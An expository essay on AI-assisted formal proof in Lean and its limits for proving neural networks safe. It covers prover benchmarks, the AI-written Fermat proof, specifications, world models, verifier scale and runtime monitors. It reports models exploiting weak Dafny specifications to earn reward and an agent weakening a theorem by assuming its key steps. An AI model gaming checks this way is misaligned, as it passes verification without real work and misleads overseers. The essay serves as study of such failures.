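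The best prover, STP, solved 27% of the problems in one attempt and 63% in 32 attempts. On five-line segments it solved 33% with 128 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 27% chance on every problem, 32 attempts would solve nearly all of them. The actual 63% suggests that many problems were beyond the prover, however often it tried. Part of the difficulty was finding the right theorem to cite. On problems that need a library theorem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 improved from 58% to 69% when Yang and colleagues gave it ten candidate theorems that included the right ones.

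Other tests point to similar weaknesses. *TheoremBench* (2026) breaks nearly 100 classical theorems into their supporting results, and finds that provers mostly solve the easy ones. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns 778 textbook exercises in optimisation and numerical mathematics into 1,000 Lean problems, many of which rely on elementary results that Mathlib lacks. In the failed attempts analysed, provers lost track of assumptions and struggled with these missing results. *MathlibLemma* (2026) collects 4,028 small statements of this kind, which mathematicians use routinely but nobody had added to Mathlib.

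### Unfamiliar definitions

Verifying a network often requires defining new objects, such as the network's file format or the physical process it controls. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well provers work with definitions that are not in Mathlib. It took 150 exercises from the Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which builds numbers, sequences and limits from scratch. Each exercise was restated with Mathlib's definitions, and the same provers were given both versions.

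| Prover | Attempts per problem | Solved with Mathlib's definitions | Solved with Tao's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 72.7% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 69.3% | 41.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 64.7% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 60.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 70.0% | 47.3% |

The specialised provers scored about 26 percentage points lower on average with Tao's definitions than with Mathlib's. They did equally well on both versions of exercises that needed no new definitions, but on exercises that needed ten or more, their average fell from 53% with Mathlib's definitions to 6% with Tao's.

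Taylor and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar definitions rather than harder mathematics, but one of their examples suggests that both contribute. The exercise is to prove backwards induction, meaning that if P(m + 1) always implies P(m), and P(n) is true, then P(m) is true for every m ≤ n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none. Tao's version needs a longer proof because it defines the natural numbers anew, so a prover must first establish basic facts about addition and order that Mathlib already contains.

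The general-purpose models lost less than most of the specialised ones. With 8 attempts per problem, GPT-5.1 did better on Tao's version than any specialised prover did with 128. All the models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones have taken on much larger tasks.

### Whole research papers

*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to formalise 20 complete papers on optimisation, including Nesterov's 1983 paper on accelerated gradient descent. The system extracts the definitions and theorems from a PDF and works out which depend on which. One agent writes each statement in Lean, another compares it with the paper, and a third repairs it if the two differ. Other agents then plan and write the proofs, starting with the results that others depend on.

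The 20 papers total 411 pages and became 110,910 lines of Lean, about 270 per page. All 20 projects compiled without unfinished proofs. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and used about 2.2 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) before a final clean-up. Bai and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on three of the papers. Both models completed all 81 proof tasks, some of which took more than 1,000 lines, but DeepSeek's model used 3.4 times as many tokens.

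These results cannot directly replace the *FormalML* scores because the problems are different, though they come from the same field and the tasks are far longer than one line. The agents could also search the library, run Lean, read its error messages and revise a failed plan, an advantage over most of the earlier provers, which wrote a whole proof in one go.

AI systems now also formalise theory they have just helped create. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes AutoOPT, which produced a 7,384-line machine-checked convergence theory for a new optimisation method. *LongTails* (2026) mentions a similar system by Lehre that designs search algorithms and proves bounds on their expected running time. In pure mathematics, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that Aristotle,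 a system from the company Harmonic, proved two open Erdős problems in Lean.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The theorem is unrelated to neural networks, but its proof needs a great deal of theory that Mathlib lacked. In October 2025, Degenne and Rothgang still listed it among the theorems that nobody had finished formalising. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents running on Claude, the company's AI model, wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026.

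The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas in about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate, according to Anthropic's technical account. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* puts it at more than five times the size of Mathlib. People reportedly gave only occasional high-level guidance.

The 11 days exclude some preparation. Several earlier attempts by Anthropic supplied about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) explains that those attempts failed because the agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated each other's work. Prove2Me is a platform that divides a large theorem into small tasks and records how they fit together. The successful run depended on this kind of organisation as well as a better prover.

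The mathematician Kevin Buzzard checked the result and described it in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026). Compiling the code took him nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, even on a machine with 96 processor cores. He also ran comparator, a program that rebuilds a proof, rechecks it and confirms that it proves the approved statement.

Buzzard leads his own project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, with £1 million over five years from EPSRC, a British research council. He had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, whereas the AI-written proof covers those results too. It follows the original argument from the 1990s, while Buzzard is formalising a more modern one. The AI-written proof was fast, but it may not have been cheap, and Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million.

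### How long people take

People can also formalise a proof quickly when they can divide the work. Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao published a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a statement about sets that are nearly closed under addition, on 13 November 2023. Degenne and Rothgang recount that 25 contributors had finished a Lean version by 5 December. The contributors had a detailed written proof and a chart of its dependencies, so many of them could work in parallel. The AI agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem divided their work similarly.

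The learning theory projects give only rough figures. Zhang and colleagues needed about 500 hours of supervised work with an AI agent, and Shangtong Zhang spent three months of his spare time on Q-learning. These figures do not show how much time AI saved, because one is in working hours and the other in calendar time, and the projects proved different things. Line counts are no better, since AI systems often write longer proofs than a person would.

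These projects may not be typical, because they all succeeded and their authors chose what to formalise. Even so, they formalised proofs that had existed only on paper, in optimisation, probability and some of the hardest number theory. A well-funded team could probably fill a gap in weeks or months where textbooks contain detailed proofs, as they do for Sobolev spaces. Theory that mathematicians have not yet worked out, such as a convergence proof for most practical versions of deep Q-learning, may take much longer.

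### Whether AI systems can write the definitions

In October 2025, Degenne and Rothgang warned that AI tools "won't help you if the library doesn't contain the right definitions and lemmas". The results from *TaoBench* support this for the models of that time. People can also take a long time to write definitions. Tan reports that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalised a theorem by Peter Scholze, a team of experts needed a month just to state a key intermediate theorem in Lean.

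By the second half of 2026, AI agents were writing definitions on a large scale. To formalise their 20 papers, Bai and colleagues needed background theory that Mathlib lacked or stated inconveniently. They used an AI system to turn part of a textbook on convex analysis into a Lean library, and added some existing results from Optlib. The Fermat proof required much more background theory. Buzzard notes that it develops a good part of Barry Mazur's work on elliptic curves, as well as Fontaine theory, which number theorists use to study symmetries of the solutions of equations.

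A missing definition is therefore no longer a reason to expect AI tools to fail. But an agent that writes its own definitions can get them wrong, and Lean can detect only some of these mistakes. *AIProver* (2026) lists four properties that a formalised proof should have. Lean can certify two of them, that the code has no type errors and no unfinished proofs, but a person or another AI system must judge the other two.

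### A definition that makes every network robust

Suppose an agent has to define local robustness. It calls a network N robust at x if there is a radius r such that N's output at any input within r of x differs from its output at x by at most 0.1.

```lean
import Mathlib

def IsRobust (N : ℝ → ℝ) (x : ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∃ r : ℝ, ∀ y, |y - x| ≤ r → |N y - N x| ≤ 0.1

theorem robust_everywhere (N : ℝ → ℝ) (x : ℝ) : IsRobust N x := by
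  refine ⟨-1, fun y h => ?_⟩
  linarith [abs_nonneg (y - x)]
```

The theorem states that every function is robust everywhere, and Lean accepts the proof. The proof uses r = −1, and no input lies within a distance of −1, so the robustness condition holds vacuously.

Requiring r to be positive would rule out this proof without fixing the definition. Every ReLU network is continuous, so for any x there is some radius, perhaps a billionth, within which the output changes by less than 0.1, and every ReLU network would still count as robust. A useful definition takes the radius as an input, so the user decides which changes the network has to withstand.

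AI systems make errors of this kind in practice. When Taylor and colleagues asked language models to extract the definitions for Tao's exercises, a model might write `IsCauchy := True`. The terms of a Cauchy sequence eventually get arbitrarily close together, but this definition makes every sequence Cauchy, including 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and the exercise becomes trivial. Taylor and colleagues also had people check the Mathlib versions of the 150 exercises. The checkers found problems, often subtle ones, in 33 of them, even though the code compiled and a language model had already judged the two versions equivalent.

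Training can encourage such shortcuts. Tan trained language models to write programs in Dafny and rewarded them whenever the verifier accepted the result. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models exploited weak specifications. For example, if a sorting program is required only to return a sorted list, one that always returns an empty list meets the specification. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their answers, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

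### Mistakes in formalised papers

Bai and colleagues had four experts compare the Lean statements with the original papers, with two experts reading each paper. They report that 21 of 494 items were unfaithful, but their counts for the individual papers would give 24 of 497. Either way, about one in twenty was unfaithful, although an AI agent had checked them all and Lean had accepted every proof. Thirteen papers had no errors, while two had six each.

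One of the errors concerned weak and strong convergence, which can differ in infinite-dimensional spaces. For example, in the space of infinite lists with a finite sum of squares, the list eₖ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The sequence of these lists converges weakly to zero, because each position is eventually zero, but not strongly, because every eₖ has length 1. The original paper claimed that the path of a certain system converges strongly if a function Φ has the Kadec–Klee property. Under this property, a weakly convergent sequence also converges strongly whenever the values of Φ along it converge to the value at the limit.

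The Lean version left out the system, so its theorem states only that if Φ has the Kadec–Klee property, then Φ has the Kadec–Klee property. The proof is `id`, the function that returns its input unchanged. To spot the mistake, a reader has to know what the paper meant by "a similar argument" and notice that the path is missing.

The system can also weaken a theorem by adding an assumption after repeated failures to prove it. Sometimes the assumption was indeed missing, because papers often leave standard assumptions unstated. But in at least one case the system assumed key facts from the proof instead of deriving them.

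Human editing also needs care. One paper studies a path x(t) that moves through a landscape Φ with friction. The AI-written definition named the path's velocity and acceleration and required them to be its first and second derivatives. Bai and colleagues replaced this with a shorter definition that uses Lean's `deriv`, which returns 0 wherever a derivative does not exist. If Φ is constant, a path that equals 1 at rational times and 0 at all other times satisfies the shorter definition, because Lean gives it zero velocity and acceleration. Bai and colleagues note that theorems using the shorter definition must still assume that the path is twice differentiable.

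Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually safe from such errors because its statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check it in a minute. If an intermediate definition does not match the textbook, the final theorem is still true, although other people may be unable to reuse that part of the code. The statement of a theorem about a network-controlled vehicle is harder to check, because a person has to read the definitions of the network, the vehicle and the forbidden states to know what it means.

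The proof assistant can have faults too. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported a bug that made Lean appear to accept a bogus short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the first test release of version 4.34.0. Such bugs are much rarer than wrong statements. Users can reduce the risk by rechecking important proofs with an independently written kernel, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

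### From generated code to a maintained library

Anthropic acknowledges that its Fermat code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Besides a valid proof, Mathlib's reviewers want definitions that fit the rest of the library and theorems general enough for others to use. Both are hard to judge automatically.

Rothgang recommends at most 200 lines per contribution. At that size, the 10.5 million lines of the Fermat proof would make 52,500 contributions, or 875 for each of Mathlib's 60 reviewers. If every reviewer handled one each working day and did nothing else, they would need about three and a half years. The 30,000-line package by Zhang and colleagues would make only 150 contributions. Reviewers could handle that many if someone first adapted the code to Mathlib's style and answered their questions.

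This last job often has no obvious owner. When four AI provers proved Schauder's fixed-point theorem for lean-eval, nobody had submitted a proof to Mathlib. Grants can pay people to do it. Under his EPSRC grant, Buzzard has promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that helps people explore the proof. That work continues, and he doubts Anthropic will do it for him. TechRadar reports that Anthropic has expanded free access and research credits for mathematicians working on formalisation, and has provided some larger grants. Such support will produce more code, but Mathlib will benefit only if some of the money pays for editing and review.

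Code outside Mathlib is still usable, with some inconvenience. AutoOPT's proofs use Lean 4.32.0, while Bai and colleagues used a test release of 4.30.0, so combining them requires updating one of the two first. Separate projects also duplicate definitions. Even within the 20 optimisation papers, two projects contained their own versions of a standard construction. Bai and colleagues' agent looks for such duplicates and proposes a shared definition, so it could do some of the work that Mathlib's reviewers do by hand.

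An engineer can prove a single safety claim without having the missing theory reviewed for Mathlib. The engineer can keep the theory in a private package, fix the version of Lean and check the whole proof there, because Lean's kernel applies the same rules to private code as to Mathlib. Other people may then have to formalise the same theory again for their own systems.

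## Whether specification, modelling and scale are the harder obstacles

If a well-funded team can fill most gaps in the libraries within months, missing theorems may not be the main obstacle to proving AI systems safe. Someone still has to define "safe", describe the world in which the system acts, and find a proof for a network that may have billions of weights.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

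*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argued that people should run powerful AI systems only with proof that the systems meet stated requirements, such as never lying and never inventing biological weapons. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) divided the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification in that model. The specification can allow a small probability of harm.

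Critics objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world. No manufacturer sells a drone with a proof that it can't crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but this could only rule out certain programming errors and didn't prove that the rover would land safely.

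Supporters replied that researchers in many fields of engineering are starting to write their models and design rules in Lean, which should make world models easier to build. They also argued that engineers can design new systems with a proof in mind. For example, a programmer can give a program a time limit and prove that it stops, even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop.

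In 2024 supporters also cited forecasts that AI systems would prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026. For formalising known mathematics, this was about right or even too cautious, given how quickly AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. Supporters expected many safety applications to follow, but there is little sign of them yet for neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a longer-term goal to require proofs from verifiers that declare a property true.

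### Why ARIA moved £18 million

ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, has put £59 million into a version of this idea, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It originally planned to give £18 million of this to a non-profit that would develop the machine-learning part. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that ARIA moved the money into tools for modelling and proof because AI had progressed faster than expected. Apparently ARIA no longer considers the AI the part that most needs public money.

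ARIA also no longer aims to build an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", because it considers such a consensus unlikely to come in time. The programme now aims to make software and infrastructure more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Much of the remaining work concerns modelling. Ammann points out that real systems combine discrete software steps with continuous motion, predictable programs with random surroundings, and ordinary components with neural networks. Existing languages such as differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets each suit some of these systems. KeYmaera X already combines programs with differential equations, but Ammann wants one framework that can combine all such languages and also cover infinite-dimensional states and uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. ARIA is funding 22 projects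 on the theory. Such a framework is mathematics that someone has to develop and formalise, so the modelling obstacle is partly a gap in the libraries.

Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A kernel can check a proof of a million lines, but people have to judge whether the theorem is the one they wanted. When Bai and colleagues had AI agents formalise optimisation papers, about one statement in twenty was unfaithful to the original. The experts could compare those statements with the written papers, but a new safety specification may have no written original.

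### Trying to define "does not deceive"

Local robustness is easy to state because its definition involves only numbers and a known function, the network. Some claims about a language model's honesty can be stated just as precisely. Suppose a model M always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and consider prompts that ask for the sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999. There are a million such prompts, and Lean can define the correct answer to each, so "M never gives a wrong sum" is an ordinary mathematical statement.

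Generalising this to require that everything M writes is true would need a mathematical definition of truth for English sentences about the world. It would also be the wrong requirement, because it would count honest mistakes as deception and allow misleading truths. A car dealer who answers a question about past accidents with "It passed its inspection last month" may be telling the truth and still deceiving the customer.

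A second attempt compares what M writes with what it "believes". Let h be the list of values inside the network when it makes a statement. One could train a probe, a simple formula w·h + c that should be positive when the network internally represents the statement as true, and then require

w·h + c > 0 whenever M makes a statement.

This is a linear inequality, which suits network verifiers. But with w = 0 and c = 1, every model counts as honest. A trained probe avoids this trivial case, but a model could still satisfy the theorem and lie, because the probe may respond to something other than belief, such as how often similar statements appeared in the training data.

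One could instead define an answer as deceptive if it makes the listener less confident of the truth. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease, and that a test detects 95% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. A healthy patient tests positive, and M correctly reports the result to the doctor. The doctor's probability that the patient is healthy should fall from 99% to about 84%, so by this definition M has deceived the doctor. To exclude such cases, the definition would have to refer to M's reasons for answering, which would again require reading beliefs and intentions from the network's internal values.

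Lean can express the claim about sums today, and it could express the other two if someone supplied a probe or a mathematical model of the listener. A larger library would not help anyone decide which formula correctly defines deception.

### What a verifier can check about a chatbot

The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, shows the progress made on a related requirement. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks. The benchmark's designers took such questions from an existing dataset, produced variants with changed letters, words or phrasing, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. For each question, they took the smallest box that contains all its variants. A network with 128 hidden units has to classify every point in the box as a question about whether the chatbot is human.

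This is local robustness again, with a box chosen to represent a meaning, but the box matches that meaning only loosely. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and the designers generated sentences for only a few of its points. Some points in the box may correspond to sentences with a different meaning, and a paraphrase that nobody thought of may lie outside it. The theorem also covers only whether the classifier recognises the question, not what the chatbot then answers.

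Verifiers' input languages used to restrict specifications too, but that problem is easier to solve. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express a property that compares two runs of a network, such as that a larger input always gives a larger output. It also lacked sine and cosine, so researchers checking predictions about a power grid had to build these functions into the network. The new version supports comparisons between runs and nonlinear operations, and most of the tools could read most of the new files.

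Supporters of formal proofs often suggest choosing properties that people can define. Nobody can write a formula for which DNA sequences are dangerous, but engineers can specify that a DNA synthesis machine must refuse any sequence without a valid digital signature from an approved authority. They could try to prove that the machine follows this rule with existing methods for software and cryptography, and biologists at the authority would decide which sequences to sign. The same approach works for the position of a car or the dose of a drug, but not for honesty, because the authority would have to judge every answer.

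Even a clear specification can be controversial. Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing. Someone has to choose the limit, and the people affected may disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

### When the world model is wrong

A theorem about a controller holds in the real world only if the world meets its assumptions. The earlier example x′ = x + u had a network that sets u within ½ of −2x whenever |x| ≤ 1, and a proof that x never leaves the interval from −1 to 1. Suppose that the real system obeys x′ = ax + u instead, because someone measured the growth rate wrongly. At x = 1, the velocity is at most

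a − 2 + ½,

which is negative as long as a is below 1.5. By symmetry the same holds at x = −1, so the system stays safe even if the true rate is almost 50% higher than the assumed one. But at a = 2, a network that outputs −2x + ½ gives x′ = ½, and x leaves the interval within four time units.

A careful engineer would therefore prove the theorem for every rate a up to, say, 1.4. This covers small measurement errors, but it doesn't help if the equation has the wrong form, for instance because the real system reacts with a delay. Similarly, the dosing controller's theorem applies only to patients whose bodies follow the assumed formula.

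Several problems in the 2026 competition used networks as world models. One was to determine whether a controller keeps a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, stable. The designers replaced the equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, because verifiers handle ReLU networks better than trigonometric functions. Another problem concerned a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. No one can describe mathematically every image that a camera might record, so the designers used a second network that generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. A proof about the combined network covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a snowy taxiway if the generator can't produce images of snow.

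Attackers make modelling errors more dangerous because they look for situations that a model leaves out. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading the same cells can change the contents of neighbouring cells. Attackers have used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to get around security measures. A proof that a program never alters a certain file normally assumes that memory keeps its contents, so the attack can succeed even though the proof is correct.

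The proof also has to be about the system that people use. For software, a user can compare a digital fingerprint of the program with the one given in the proof. Confirming that a physical machine has the circuits and sensors described in its documents is much harder. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, because a regulator will accept a proof only with good reason to believe that it applies to the right product.

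### How much a library of physics would help

A library of physics and engineering could supply the step from accepted laws to useful bounds. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with mv′ = −kx and x′ = v. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

and the derivative of E is v·(mv′ + kx) = 0. The energy never changes, so |x| can never exceed √(2E/k). For m = 1, k = 4 and a start at rest at x = 1, the energy is 2 and the mass stays within 1 of the centre forever. Nobody has to simulate the motion to know this, and an engineer who could cite the theorem would only have to supply the numbers.

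The theorem assumes that the stiffness stays constant. If the spring weakens from k = 4 to k = 1 as the mass passes the centre, the energy is still 2, but the mass swings out to √(2·2/1) = 2. An engineer cannot learn from a library how a particular spring will age, but the library can list the theorem's assumptions so that the engineer knows what to measure and how often.

The laws of physics governing ordinary matter agree with experiments extremely well, but nobody can calculate from them how a new virus will affect a human body. Supporters sometimes argue that a complete world model is possible in principle because physicists already know these laws. Engineers instead work with approximations, such as equations for beams, fluids or circuits, and justify them largely through measurements. A library can contain such an approximation and proofs of its consequences, but the evidence that it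 fits a given bridge or patient has to come from outside the library.

If engineers also formalised design rules in Lean, such as those for bridges, a builder could supply a proof that a design follows them, and the client could check the proof without trusting the builder. But people wrote those rules for designers who want the bridge to stand. An AI system that searches millions of designs for the cheapest one might find a design that satisfies every rule and fails in a way their authors never considered. The libraries would therefore prevent many calculation errors and save much of the work of building a model, but they wouldn't establish that the model is right. This may be enough to make proofs practical for vehicles and machines with well-tested equations, but there is no comparable set of equations for human bodies or human beliefs.

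### The networks that verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for network verifiers, gives the best evidence on scale. In July 2026, 13 tools tried to prove or disprove properties of several hundred networks within fixed time limits. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It found counterexamples for 1,182 and reported that the property holds for the other 1,982. The table gives results from Ladner and colleagues for some of the benchmarks, counting a network's weights and offsets as its parameters.

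| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

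The number of parameters is only part of the difficulty. The image generators include much larger networks than the classifiers, but only five inputs vary, so a verifier can divide the input region into small pieces. The generator results also include 12 counterexamples and 8 proofs, and counterexamples are often easier to find than proofs on a large network.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the 100-class benchmark and left out images that a simple method could already verify, so 80% understates how well the tools do on typical images. On a harder benchmark of 60 problems, which uses classifiers specially trained for verification, α,β-CROWN settled 63%. The designer had chosen many problems that take a long time. When he ran the same tool on all 60,000 problems for these networks, with up to 1,000 seconds for each, only 5% remained unsettled. A larger network was still harder to verify. For one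 kind of photograph, widening the network raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but it also raised the share of problems that ran out of time from 6.6% to 14.3%.

Many of these claims cover very small changes. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Language models are also far larger than the networks in the competition. A model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the two 100-class image classifiers. The competition includes two transformers that classify images, but their designers kept them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify.

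AI has made it much quicker to write a verifier. Two people had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck, the tool in second place, over two months. It settled 3,108 problems, almost as many as α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research. But it had trouble with much the same problems, with 79% on the 100-class classifiers and 55% on the hard benchmark. This suggests that the remaining problems need better methods more than extra programmers.

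Several established tools also gave wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. A user who needs a reliable theorem therefore still has to check a certificate.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

Someone who knows how a network works may be able to find a much shorter proof than a verifier can, because a verifier treats the network as a mass of numbers. Consider a simplified attention layer that should return the largest of k whole numbers between 0 and 63. It averages the numbers, weighting each number x in proportion to e^(βx), and rounds the result. With k = 10, there are 64¹⁰ possible inputs, about 10¹⁸. Trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 36 years.

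Now let m be the largest number and write g for the gap between m and any other number. The average falls short of m by

(sum of g·e^(−βg)) / (sum of e^(−βg)).

The denominator is at least 1, because m itself has a gap of 0. For β ≥ 1, the terms in the numerator are largest when g = 1, so the shortfall is at most (k − 1)·e^(−β). With β = 4 and k = 10, this bound is about 0.165, so a proof of a few lines shows that rounding always gives the right answer, without 10¹⁸ separate checks.

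The short proof is less precise than a full check. For k = 40, its bound is 0.71, which is too large to guarantee correct rounding, although the true shortfall never exceeds 0.42. Keeping track of the denominator gives the exact value but makes the proof longer.

Trained networks are also less regular than this formula. If training produced exponents that differed irregularly from βx by up to 0.6, the bound would grow by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3. For k = 10, it would rise from 0.165 to 0.55. The short proof would then no longer work, even though the network might still be right on every input.

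Gross and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to return the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. Patternless errors like those above were a major difficulty because they accumulate. Nobody yet has an explanation of an entire large language model that is accurate enough to start such a proof.

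### Proving the system safe without verifying the network

Checking each of the network's actions before it takes effect can sometimes avoid the problem of scale. In the simplified example of a car that must never reach position 0, a small program can test whether the network's output velocity keeps the car at a positive position until the next decision. If it doesn't, the program sets the velocity to 0. The car is then safe with any network, even one with a trillion parameters, so nobody has to verify the network. Ammann describes such combinations of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as one of the programme's targets.

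The same idea applies when an AI system writes software. It can supply a proof with the program, and a kernel can check the proof without any information about the AI system. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a helicopter. Such proofs have required much more effort as programs grew. AI provers could change that, and this possibility is a large part of ARIA's reason for starting with cybersecurity.

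Both methods still need a correct model, a specification that a program can check, and a safe alternative for when a check fails. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so someone has to prove that its backup controller is safe. A chatbot monitor could withhold an answer, but it would first need a test for whether the answer is deceptive.
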